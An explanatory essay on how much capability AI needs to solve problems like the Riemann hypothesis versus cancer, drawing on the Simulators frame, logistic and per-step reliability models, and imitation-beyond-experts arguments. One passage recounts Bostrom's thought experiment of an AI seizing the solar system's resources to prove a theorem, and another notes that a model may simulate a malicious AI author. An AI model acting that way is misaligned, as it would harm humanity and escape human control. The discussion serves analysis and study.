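# Whether AI can solve problems as hard as the Riemann hypothesis or cancer, and how much extra intelligence that takes

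## What is being asked, and what makes a problem hard?

For decades, people who wondered how far artificial intelligence could go tended to ask whether it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, or cure cancer. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's language model, Claude, but as of December nobody has cured cancer.

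AI has now solved at least one problem that the best human researchers could not. The question now is how much capability each kind of problem takes, where capability means how hard a task a model can do. Cancer may simply need a more capable model than the Riemann hypothesis did. But capability may not be the main thing missing, in which case a proof in number theory is weak evidence that AI can solve problems in medicine.

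### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, because a bigger number has more smaller numbers that might divide it. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* counts 25 primes between 0 and 100, but only 16 between 1,000 and 1,100. As a teenager in the late 1700s, Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of primes and found that this thinning follows a smooth curve, which gives a good estimate of how many primes lie below any number x. The estimate is never perfect, and the Riemann hypothesis is in effect a claim about how large the error can get.

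Bernhard Riemann came at this in 1859 through what mathematicians now call the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Leonhard Euler had already shown that this sum over all whole numbers equals a product with one factor for each prime, which is why the function holds information about primes. Riemann let s be a complex number, a point on a plane with a horizontal coordinate (the real part) and a vertical one (the imaginary part). He also extended the function to points where the sum never settles on a value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. All its other zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the line down the middle of that strip, called the critical line, where the real part is ½.

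An exact formula links the zeros back to the primes. Riemann's count of the primes below x starts from a smooth estimate and adds a wave-like correction for each zero. A zero with real part β contributes a wave that grows roughly like $x^{\beta}$. If every β is ½, the error in the smooth estimate grows about as fast as the square root of x, which is the slowest growth possible. *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) explains that a zero off the critical line would have a mirror image on the other side. One of the two would then have a real part above ½, and its wave would push the count of primes further from the smooth estimate.

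Riemann computed the first few zeros by hand, and people have been checking more ever since. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the later records, among them 15 zeros in 1903, Alan Turing's 1,104 on an early computer in 1950, and 1.5 billion in 1986. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to $3\cdot 10^{12}$*, took the count to 12,363,153,437,138. They rescaled the zeta function along the critical line so that its values there are real numbers. Wherever those values change sign, there must be a zero on the line. A technique of Turing's then confirms how many zeros the whole strip contains up to a given height. If the two counts agree, every zero up to that height is on the line. The counts agreed, in a computation that took 7.5 million core hours.

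Checking twelve trillion zeros proved nothing about the rest, because there are infinitely many. Numerical evidence can mislead in number theory, and Platt and Trudgian mention a well-known example. Gauss's kind of estimate for the number of primes below a given number is too high for every number anyone has checked, up to $10^{19}$. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often.

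The checks did buy something. Lowell Schoenfeld had proved in 1976 that, if the hypothesis holds, a certain weighted count of primes up to x (written ψ(x), and expected to come out near x) obeys

$$|\psi(x) - x| \le \frac{1}{8\pi}\sqrt{x}\,\log^2 x \quad \text{for } x > 59.$$

At x equal to one trillion, the bound allows an error of about 30 million, or 0.003 percent. Platt and Trudgian's computation shows that the bound holds for all x up to about $2.17 \cdot 10^{25}$ without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Showing that it holds for all larger x would require a proof.

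### Cancer

Cancer is more than a hundred diseases in which cells multiply uncontrollably and spread to other parts of the body. They begin in different tissues and from different mutations, and two patients with the same diagnosis can respond differently to the same drug. "Solving" cancer could mean curing one type, which doctors already do for most testicular cancers and most childhood leukaemias. It could also mean finding one treatment that works on every type, though such a treatment may not exist. Or it could mean enabling people to live with the disease for decades, or preventing it, as vaccination against human papillomavirus prevents most cervical cancer. Someone who predicts that AI will "cure cancer" could be right or wrong depending on which of these they mean. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is a single statement that a proof would settle.

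### Three sources of difficulty

A problem can be hard because nobody has found the right idea. It can also be hard because answers are difficult to check, which makes it difficult to tell good ideas from bad ones. Or nobody may have run the experiment that would produce the facts needed to settle it.

Some problems are hard because they need new ideas. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in a March 2026 interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or a new connection found between distant areas. Many other unsolved problems don't need this. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, in an interview with Epoch AI before the proof, described problems that mainly lack attention, because perhaps ten people in the world understand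 the words in the statement and none of them has had the time to work on it. His example of a hard problem of this sort was whether a finite group called M23 can arise as the symmetries of the solutions of a polynomial equation. Litt was sure it would be solved if the US government spent a substantial part of its mathematics budget on it.

A solver may lack an idea because it is unable to come up with it, or because it hasn't made enough attempts. Human mathematicians had made a great many attempts at the Riemann hypothesis, and they had a model to copy. Around 1940, André Weil proved an analogous statement about curves over finite fields. By Litt's account, people expected the original to follow soon, but it didn't. Some steps in Weil's proof make no sense when applied to the whole numbers, and nobody knew how to replace them. Cancer has also had plenty of attention, but the effort is spread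 over far more questions, and some of those probably have too few people working on them, in the way Litt described.

The two problems differ most in how their solutions can be checked. Researchers call anything that tells a right answer from a wrong one a verifier. For mathematics the best verifier is now Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified Alpöge's proof the day after its release, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone must still confirm that the formal statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier, related statement, but they can do this by reading that short statement without reading the whole proof.

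A verifier that is quick and easy to run also lets a solver search by trying many candidates, most of them wrong. AlphaEvolve, for example, is an AI system that writes its candidate solutions as code. Kyu-Hwan Lee of the University of Connecticut said of it in Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) that even if eight ideas in ten are wrong, the other two can start new research. A cancer drug must ultimately be tested in patients, and eight failures in ten there would mean years of work and people on treatments that did not help them.

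A problem can also be hard because facts are missing. The Riemann hypothesis isn't hard in this way, because a proof follows from axioms mathematicians already have, and a sufficiently able thinker could in principle find it without any new observations. Mathematicians do sometimes have to wait for someone to prove another theorem first. Litt described a problem that he took up in 2016 and solved in 2024 with the help of a result from 2023. But more thinking can produce a missing theorem, whereas if existing measurements don't settle whether a new compound damages the human liver, someone has to make new ones.

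Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that the sciences range from deductive to inductive, and that AI's advantage shrinks toward the inductive end, where experiments are needed to choose between theories that all look viable. In one of its examples, an OpenAI researcher failed to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity out of 400 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models read and write). This seems like the right scale to use, but the example is weaker than it looks, because the model may have lacked ability as well as data.

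Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, regards the proof as the greatest intellectual feat on record, but he still considers experimentation an obstacle. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* quotes his list of what still keeps AI from outdoing the best humans everywhere: "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation." Wang's larger claim is that intelligence is no longer on that list, but one theorem can't establish that for biology. Even if he is right about intelligence, cancer could still take a long time to solve if experimentation turns out to be most of the work in medicine.

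People are bad at judging how hard a problem is before someone solves it. Litt suggested that the best way to judge may be to look at the structure of the finished proof, but also called this a little dangerous. Once a model has produced a proof, people can decide that the problem was never so hard. The only protection is to check what they said beforehand. In this case, Tao had speculated only weeks before the announcement that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

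### How a language model comes at a problem

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text, one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a verifier to determine which attempts succeeded. Dong-A Ilbo reported that Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way on about 80 million mathematical statements written in Lean. In 2024, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

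Test-time compute is the computing that a trained model uses while it works on a particular problem. It can be used for longer reasoning, more attempts, or many copies of the model working in parallel. Roughly, training raises a model's ability, and test-time compute allows more attempts. If a problem requires a measurement that nobody has taken, neither is enough unless the model can also get an experiment run.

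### The hypothesis as a yardstick for AI

People worried about AI were using the Riemann hypothesis as an example long before any machine could make headway on it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose task is to prove the hypothesis. The AI wipes out humanity by turning the solar system into "computronium", which JoshuaFox, in *Computronium*, defines as matter arranged in the best possible way for computing. Bostrom calls this type of failure "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI puts most resources into equipment for reaching its goal, at our expense, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the chapter. The idea may be older than Bostrom's book. Alignment Forum's *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* tentatively credits it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

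Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is about goals. A theorem makes a good example because wanting to prove one sounds so harmless. But the story also assumes that a machine stuck on the hypothesis would always have a use for more hardware. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude did the work in about six weeks. This doesn't affect Bostrom's argument about goals, but it does suggest that the problem was much smaller than the thought experiment made it seem.

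Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, was alarmed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a reaction reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he described the hypothesis as the one mathematical result "named, in advance, as the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of 15 percent enriched uranium. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the worry is what else the same production line can make. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, including building better AI.

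When AI solved earlier famous problems, one could reasonably ask whether they just happened to be easy for it. That is much harder to say about a problem that people had singled out years in advance, so this choice of yardstick partly addresses Litt's worry about judging difficulty in hindsight. But solving such a problem doesn't show how far the ability extends. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the proof doesn't reach much beyond mathematics and code, so a model might settle the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's own condition is also narrower than "anything". A cancer treatment can be tested, but the test takes years and requires patients.

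## Why would a more capable simulator matter most for the hardest problems?

In September 2022, a pseudonymous AI researcher called janus published *Simulators*, an essay about what kind of thing a language model is. The essay makes a claim about how skilled the characters that a model plays can be. With a few extra assumptions, this claim implies that making models more capable matters little for easy problems and a great deal for the hardest ones.

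### Simulators and simulacra

In a summary of an essay by janus on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, only ever continued a text. If the text so far was a question, an answer was one plausible continuation, but so was another question. According to janus, GPT-3 didn't fit any of the ways writers on AI safety used to picture powerful AI, which were an agent with a built-in goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions.

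The essay calls a model like this a simulator. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Repeating this plays out whatever the text describes, such as a quarrel between two people or a mathematician working on a proof. These characters and processes are simulacra. The simulator is like the laws of physics, which govern both a student who fails an algebra exam and one who passes it, so the first student's failure doesn't show that the laws of physics are bad at algebra. Likewise, a wrong answer from a language model shows what one simulacrum could do, and a different prompt might bring out a better one. In an example that Astral Codex Ten retells, a user got a dumb answer to a question, then a smart one after asking how a super-smart AI would answer it.

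The essay's thesis is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". A strong model can play a hopeless student, but no prompt can make a weak model play a great mathematician, because the model has to do all of the character's thinking. The bound comes from the model and not from the people whose writing it learned from, although whether prediction can take a model past those people is a separate dispute.

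### Asking for a paper from the future

If a model will simulate anything, someone could try asking it for a proof directly instead of having it simulate a mathematician looking for one. They could type the title page of a paper from the year 2100, "A Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis", and let the model write the rest.

*Conditioning Generative Models* gives an elaborate version of this for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its prompt describes a world that bans research on more capable AI in 2000, spends 2 percent of GDP on alignment, and announces a solution in the year 4000. Proof checkers and independent researchers confirm the solution over the next century. The prompt ends where the textbook's contents would begin, so the model has to write them.

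The post assumes a model that stays accurate whatever the prompt describes, and concedes that much of its argument depends on this assumption. But janus thought that asking a model of finite power for a finished article is probably a poor way to answer a hard question, because people don't discover things in the order they write them up. A definition on page 2 of a paper may have come from two years of failed attempts. A model that writes the paper from the top has to produce that definition from only a title and an introduction, with a limited amount of computing per token. Unless it can already work out the whole proof, it will write something that looks like a key definition and then defend it for the rest of the paper.

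So janus wanted the model to simulate a process that looks for the truth. In mathematics, it could simulate a researcher who tries a special case, notices where it breaks, and asks a better question. Each line the model writes gives later lines something to build on, and the model does its computing before it commits to an answer. Today's reasoning models do something similar when they write out long trains of thought before they reply.

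Another problem with a future-dated prompt is that the model may still predict text written in the present. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes giving GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was no single solution and then discussed what one might involve, which is a fair prediction of what a document with that title would contain. When the prompt set the text in the future, GPT-3.5 still tended to use "today" to mean the present.

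The same work argues that prompting in general has a limit: asking for a plausible document won't get a task done if the model has no representation of anyone who could plausibly do it, even if the model itself is able to. Asking for something extraordinary can also change which author the model simulates. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. A request for superhuman research may therefore lead the model to simulate an AI author, which might be malicious.

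### From the bound to the hardest problems

The argument about hard problems needs two further steps, which are a reconstruction because janus doesn't take them in *Simulators*. Suppose that tasks can be ordered by difficulty and that the model's bound falls somewhere in that order. If a task lies below the bound, some simulacrum can do it, and the user only has to find a prompt that produces that simulacrum, so a better simulator adds little. If the task lies above the bound, no prompt will work because the model can't simulate anyone capable enough, so only a better simulator helps.

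Nobody seems to have stated this conclusion in quite these terms. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (Towards Keeperhood, 2024) perhaps comes closest. It argues that around Einstein's level, fairly small changes in intelligence bring large changes in what someone can accomplish, and that Einstein was only a bit better than the other leading physicists at reasoning and seeing deep connections but achieved much more. This is a claim about minds in general, and Einstein is weak evidence for it, because a physicist's achievements also depend on which problems are ready to be solved at the time.

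The reconstruction oversimplifies the role of prompting, which can matter for very hard problems too. A problem that no human has solved can still be within a model's bound but require the right prompt. In a footnote to its account of Claude's work on the zeta function, Anthropic mentions that an encouraging prompt helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

The argument can also become circular. If a model's "power" just means the hardest thing that any of its simulacra can do, then harder problems need more power by definition, which tells us nothing about the Riemann hypothesis or cancer. The argument is informative only if it includes a claim about how much the chance of success rises with capability.

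### Capability against difficulty

A real model doesn't solve everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. It is more realistic to let the chance of success fall gradually as problems get harder. A simple way to do this is the logistic curve, which test designers use to relate a student's ability to the difficulty of a question:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c-d)}}$$

Here c is the model's capability, d is the problem's difficulty on the same scale, and P is the chance that the model solves the problem in one attempt. When c equals d, the chance is 50 percent. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, come out as

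$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{c-d}$$

so a fixed gain in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every problem, easy or hard. Take a gain of 2.3 units, which multiplies the odds by ten:

| Chance before | Chance after | Times more likely | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 5.3 | 42.6 |
| 24% | 76% | 3.2 | 52 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 1.8 | 40.9 |
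| 90% | 98.9% | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1.01 | 0.9 |

On the hardest problems, the better model is almost ten times as likely to succeed as the old one. But the gain in percentage points is largest on problems of medium difficulty, which the old model usually failed and the new one usually solves. If you have one problem and one attempt, raising the chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent makes almost no difference.

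With a thousand such problems, the better model raises the expected number of solutions from 1 to about 10, and with a thousand problems at the easy end, from 990 to 999. The gain is about nine problems in both cases, but at the easy end you could probably have got those nine by asking the old model again. At the hard end, you would have needed something like a thousand attempts at each problem with the old model, and some way of recognising the one that worked.

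A few equal gains in capability can also make a hard problem easy. If the chance of success starts at 0.1 percent, repeating the same gain raises it to 1 percent, then 9, 50 and 91. Somebody who gave each new model two or three tries would probably see nothing from the first few models and then a sudden breakthrough, even though every gain was the same size. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* warns of a similar effect on tasks that are hard to check, where an ability such as coming up with research ideas may improve unnoticed and then appear all at once. Progress on the Riemann hypothesis looked a bit like this from the outside. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that Claude had tried to prove the full hypothesis but had only improved the lower bound on the share of zeros on the critical line. Alpöge's proof with Claude followed in November. Equal gains in capability could explain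 that jump, but so could a better prompt or many more attempts.

A commenter in *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* points out that however capable a model gets, it will still have less than a 1 percent chance of solving some problems a little harder than the ones it can handle. The same commenter expects the first minds to reach a new level of difficulty to find many problems there that they can solve easily. If so, each gain in capability is most useful just after it arrives, and its benefits shrink as that level of ability becomes common.

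We can't tell from the formula how far c can rise. The newsletter Noahpinion carries the opposing view that raising intelligence is like "making the ball rounder", because polishing a nearly spherical ball hardly changes it. On that view, the cleverest humans are already close to the limit, and a problem far beyond them will stay far beyond everyone. According to the same passage, though, machines can have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall. These count as capability in the sense used here if they help a model solve harder problems, so the passage limits AI less than the ball comparison suggests.

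### Long chains of steps

Some problems are hard because they are long, even if no single step is difficult. If a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins everything, then the chance of finishing is $p^n$. Compare a model that is right 99 percent of the time per step with one that is right 99.9 percent of the time:

| Steps | Success at 0.99 per step | Success at 0.999 per step |
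|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

The better model is slightly more reliable over ten steps, but about 8,500 times as likely to succeed over 1,000. This is the same gain, from 99 to 99.9 percent, that looked negligible in the bottom row of the previous table. A test made of short questions would hardly distinguish the two models.

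Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task a model can manage. The longest task that it completes with probability s has about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a 50 percent chance, this gives 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, so making a tenth as many mistakes allows tasks ten times as long. Here too the biggest gain in percentage points lies in the middle, at about 255 steps, and a task of 10,000 steps is out of reach for both models.

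This helps with an older disagreement about scale. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* argued that making language models bigger mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have and doesn't add fundamentally new ones. That could be true of every step and still mislead about whole tasks. The two models above differ only by a factor of ten in noise, but one can do a thousand-step task that the other essentially never finishes.

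*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) measured how often a model trained to operate software through its screen succeeded at individual steps and at whole tasks. The model got 64 to 71 percent of steps right, so $p^n$ predicts that it should complete 11 to 18 percent of five-step tasks and 7 to 13 percent of six-step tasks. It actually completed 21.3 percent and 7.6 percent. That is about as close a match as one could hope for, given that the model is old and weak and the tasks are short.

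A newer experiment tests the claim more directly because it follows one model as it improves. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model learned to write chains of Bash commands (instructions typed to a computer's operating system). Between the first and third rounds of training, its accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points on chains of six commands and 10.3 points on chains of five, but by at most 4.1 points on shorter ones. The longest chains gained most, as we'd expect from the argument. However, accuracy on the longer chains also rose when the model could already write each individual command correctly. So part of the improvement came from getting better at combining commands, which $p^n$ doesn't account for.

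Length doesn't always make a task harder. *StepBench* (2026) tests models on everyday procedures. At spotting an incorrect step, Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.3 percent on procedures of nine or more steps and 68.5 percent on those with four, possibly because a longer procedure gives more context for noticing the error. Length did lower scores when models had to put shuffled steps back in order. GPT-5.6 got the exact order 86.8 percent of the time for two steps and 33.1 percent for nine or more. Part of that drop comes from strict marking, since some steps can be swapped without harm, and most of its wrong answers were close to the reference order.

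### When mistakes breed mistakes, and when something catches them

The formula assumes that each step is independent of the others. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of those that answered without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99 percent accurate on each turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

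The models made mistakes more often as they went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled a long, error-free record better, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Because one mistake makes the next more likely, a real chain's chance of success can be lower than $p^n$.

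The odds of completing a long task can also be much better, because people and models can notice mistakes and go back to fix them. Suppose a model gets one step in a hundred wrong, and a checker catches nine out of ten errors and makes the model redo those steps. About one step in a thousand then goes wrong unnoticed, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about 36 percent. This is almost the same as the chance for a model that is 99.9 percent reliable at each step and has no checker. On long tasks, a good checker can therefore help as much as a large gain in capability.

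In mathematics, Lean rejects invalid steps, so a mistake delays the proof but doesn't invalidate it. Lean also accepts valid steps that don't help prove the theorem, so the remaining difficulty is finding the right idea, which the logistic curve models better. In medicine, a mistake such as picking the wrong protein as a drug target can go unnoticed until the trials. The reliability of each judgement therefore matters more in medicine. This alone would make capability more valuable for cancer than for the Riemann hypothesis.

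But cancer research also runs into missing facts, and neither formula has a place for those. Suppose the evidence leaves twenty compounds looking equally promising, and only one of them works. The best possible reasoner picks it 5 percent of the time. The chance of success is then

$$P = q \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c-d)}}$$

with q equal to 0.05, and no amount of capability lifts it above 5 percent. A more capable model might notice that the evidence does rule out some of the twenty, or design an experiment that separates them quickly. Someone still has to run the experiment.

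Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* makes a similar argument about virtual worlds, software that imitates a physical environment so an AI can practise in it. Waymo could build a realistic virtual road because it had tens of millions of miles of real driving to check it against. China couldn't do the same for an invasion, because it can't stage repeated practice invasions to collect the data. For the Riemann hypothesis, q is 1, because a proof needs no new measurements.

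### Are trained models still simulators?

The essay was about models that had only been pre-trained. The models people use now have also had a lot of reinforcement learning. If that training turns them into something other than simulators, an argument based on simulators may no longer apply.

Astral Codex Ten argued that this kind of training changes a model less than it appears to. A model that human raters reward for being helpful and honest is still simulating, but it always simulates the same helpful, honest character. That was a reasonable reading of ChatGPT, which learned from people's ratings of its answers. It is less obviously right for a model that spent much of its training being rewarded for correct proofs and working code.

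Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, used to argue publicly that language models were just simulators and that a little further training wouldn't change this much, so people could safely build superhuman assistants from them. Gillen has since retracted this. To do research at a superhuman level, a system has to get past obstacles nobody foresaw, and Gillen thinks it can only do that by choosing actions based on where they lead. Gillen also says nobody is really training models to be faithful simulations of people, since that would sacrifice too much competence. Gillen's main concern is safety, but the point about obstacles applies here too. A model stuck halfway through a proof needs the step that gets it unstuck, which may not be the step a typical mathematician would write next.

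Other critics doubt that "simulator" was ever the right word. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* argues that language models are predictors, and that a system can predict very well and still be very bad at generating plausible text. Guessing the next line of someone else's correct proof is easier than writing your own proof, where every line depends on earlier lines that you also had to get right.

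The running-total experiment gives some evidence on this. A model that continues text in the likeliest way should make more mistakes after a record full of mistakes, because the record looks like the work of someone careless, and the ordinary models did. But when Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, the effect disappeared, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In September 2025 GPT-5, another reasoning model, could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy, or roughly one slip in 10,000 steps. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models away from continuing the text and toward completing the task. Another possibility is that reasoning models just don't use their earlier answers, which could have the same effect as deleting the record, a change that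 helped the ordinary models too.

If reinforcement learning does make models less like simulators, it most weakens the "not below" part of janus's thesis. A model trained to succeed already tends to play someone competent, so there is less hidden skill for a clever prompt to bring out. The upper bound still holds, because anything that solves problems will find some too hard, whether or not it is a simulator. Both formulas also still hold, since they include only the chance of success and not where the skill comes from. For the same reason, they give prediction no special role. A company that wants to solve harder problems could train a better predictor or do more reinforcement learning on the one it has, and the argument doesn't show which would work better.

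## Can a system trained on human text go beyond the humans who wrote it?

According to janus, the skill of the characters a model can play depends on the model, not on the people whose writing it learned from. An obvious objection is that pre-training makes a model give more probability to whatever a person wrote next. Before November 2026 nobody had written a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but plenty of people had written incorrect ones, so a model given the title of a supposed proof should have predicted an incorrect one. More training should make the model a better copy of human mathematicians, and a perfect copy would get stuck where they did.

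Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this. Suppose that k experts answer questions, that each answer in the training data comes from an expert picked at random, and that the model learns the resulting mix of answers perfectly. If the model then answers by drawing at random from that mix, and expert i has an average score of $R_i$, the model's average score is

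$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{k}\left(R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_k\right) \le \max_i R_i$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so this model never beats the best expert and usually does worse. The mathematics is right, so a model can outperform the people who wrote its training text only if one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The proof assumes that the authors and the model face the same task, but Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that they often don't. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" could pick 89 and 97 and then multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a moment,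 but nobody knows a practical way to predict them from their product.

Ordinary text contains milder versions of this. A scientist writing a paper copies the results from the instruments, but the model has to work out how the experiment went. A writer may spend a week revising an essay, but the model has to predict the finished wording straight away. So pre-training keeps rewarding improvement well past the level of the people who wrote the text.

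Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with this in principle but doubted that we can learn much about the models people actually build from the difficulty of their task. Christiano's example was a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games hasn't learned anything about encryption. It would be silly to call that program brilliant because its task is hard.

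Christiano also asked where a model's useful thinking comes from. You can ask a model to predict how a news story turns out, or to predict the reasoning of a person trying to work that out. If the second request gets better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people take. Christiano expected AI to transform the world long before models could do without such copying, so the question can be studied with experiments.

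A commenter under Yudkowsky's post made a similar objection, that offering someone a million dollars to settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, within five minutes doesn't make them any smarter. Yudkowsky answered that the post was only meant to rebut the claim that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the text. The post does rebut that claim, but human-level prediction is far from perfect prediction, and the argument doesn't establish how much of that gap a real model will close.

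### How imitation can beat the people it copies

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives a more detailed answer. In Cunningham's formal model, people learn the answers to some questions about the world, guess the rest, and write their answers down. A computer then learns to predict what they write. Cunningham finds five ways the computer can end up knowing more than the people do.

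The simplest is that errors cancel out. Say the right answer to a question is 100, and three people answer 90, 104 and 112. They are off by 10, 4 and 12, or about 8.7 on average. The mean of their answers is 102, which is off by only 2. If n people make independent errors of typical size σ, and no error that they all share, the typical error of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so with a hundred people it is ten times smaller. But if everybody also overestimates by 20, the mean will be about 20 too high no matter how many people you ask. Averaging helps when people roughly know the answer. You can't average a thousand failed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis into a correct one.

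Specialisation also helps. People tend to write about what they know, so the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question doesn't hold. A model can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, so it may do better than either of them across both subjects. The same tendency can also lead it to repeat errors, since it will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

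Cunningham's third mechanism, interpolation, matters more for mathematics. Suppose x, y and z are unknown numbers. One person has learned that x + y + z = 8 and x − y + z = 4, so they know that y = 2. Another has learned that x + y + z = 8 and x + y − z = 6, so they know that z = 1. Neither can work out x − y − z, but a computer given both sets of equations can work out that x = 5 and therefore that x − y − z = 2. Something similar could solve an open problem that requires connecting two fields when no one person knows both well. It is harder to see how interpolation could produce a new type of mathematics, if that is what a problem needs.

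The computer may also start from better assumptions about what patterns to expect. Suppose its training text includes many astronomical observations that follow a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If you ask where Venus will be on June 16, it should answer as an astronomer would, mistakes included. But if you ask it to complete the sentence "On June 16 Venus was observed to be", it should give the position that fits the cycle. The last mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can often recognize a persuasive text or an attractive picture without being able to produce one. A computer that has learned to predict those judgements can search for something that scores higher than anything people have made.

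Cunningham separates several meanings of "superhuman". By cancelling errors and combining what specialists know, a computer can outperform the average person, and even the best single person across many questions. It needs one of the other three mechanisms to beat the best person on each individual question, which is what solving an open problem requires. In 2023 Cunningham couldn't name a clear-cut question that a language model could answer and no human could.

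In the same formal model, a system that imitates people can also do worse than they do. This happens when people record only some of what they observed, or write confidently about things they don't know. Mathematicians routinely do the first when they publish a proof and leave out most of the failed attempts.

### What happened in chess

Zhang and colleagues tested the error-cancelling idea on chess. Using human games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion from January to October 2023, they trained small models to predict the text of a game one character at a time. They did not give the models the rules or show them the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

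The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely options. At temperature 1, it draws moves in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, as the proof assumes. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a vote among the players it learned from. If 40 of 100 players find the best move in a position and the other 60 split evenly over ten bad ones, the model plays the best move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1 and almost every time near 0.

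At a temperature of 0.001, the model capped at 1,000 played at around 1,450, and the one capped at 1,300 played at around 1,500. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the vote avoided a serious blunder. On average, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position.

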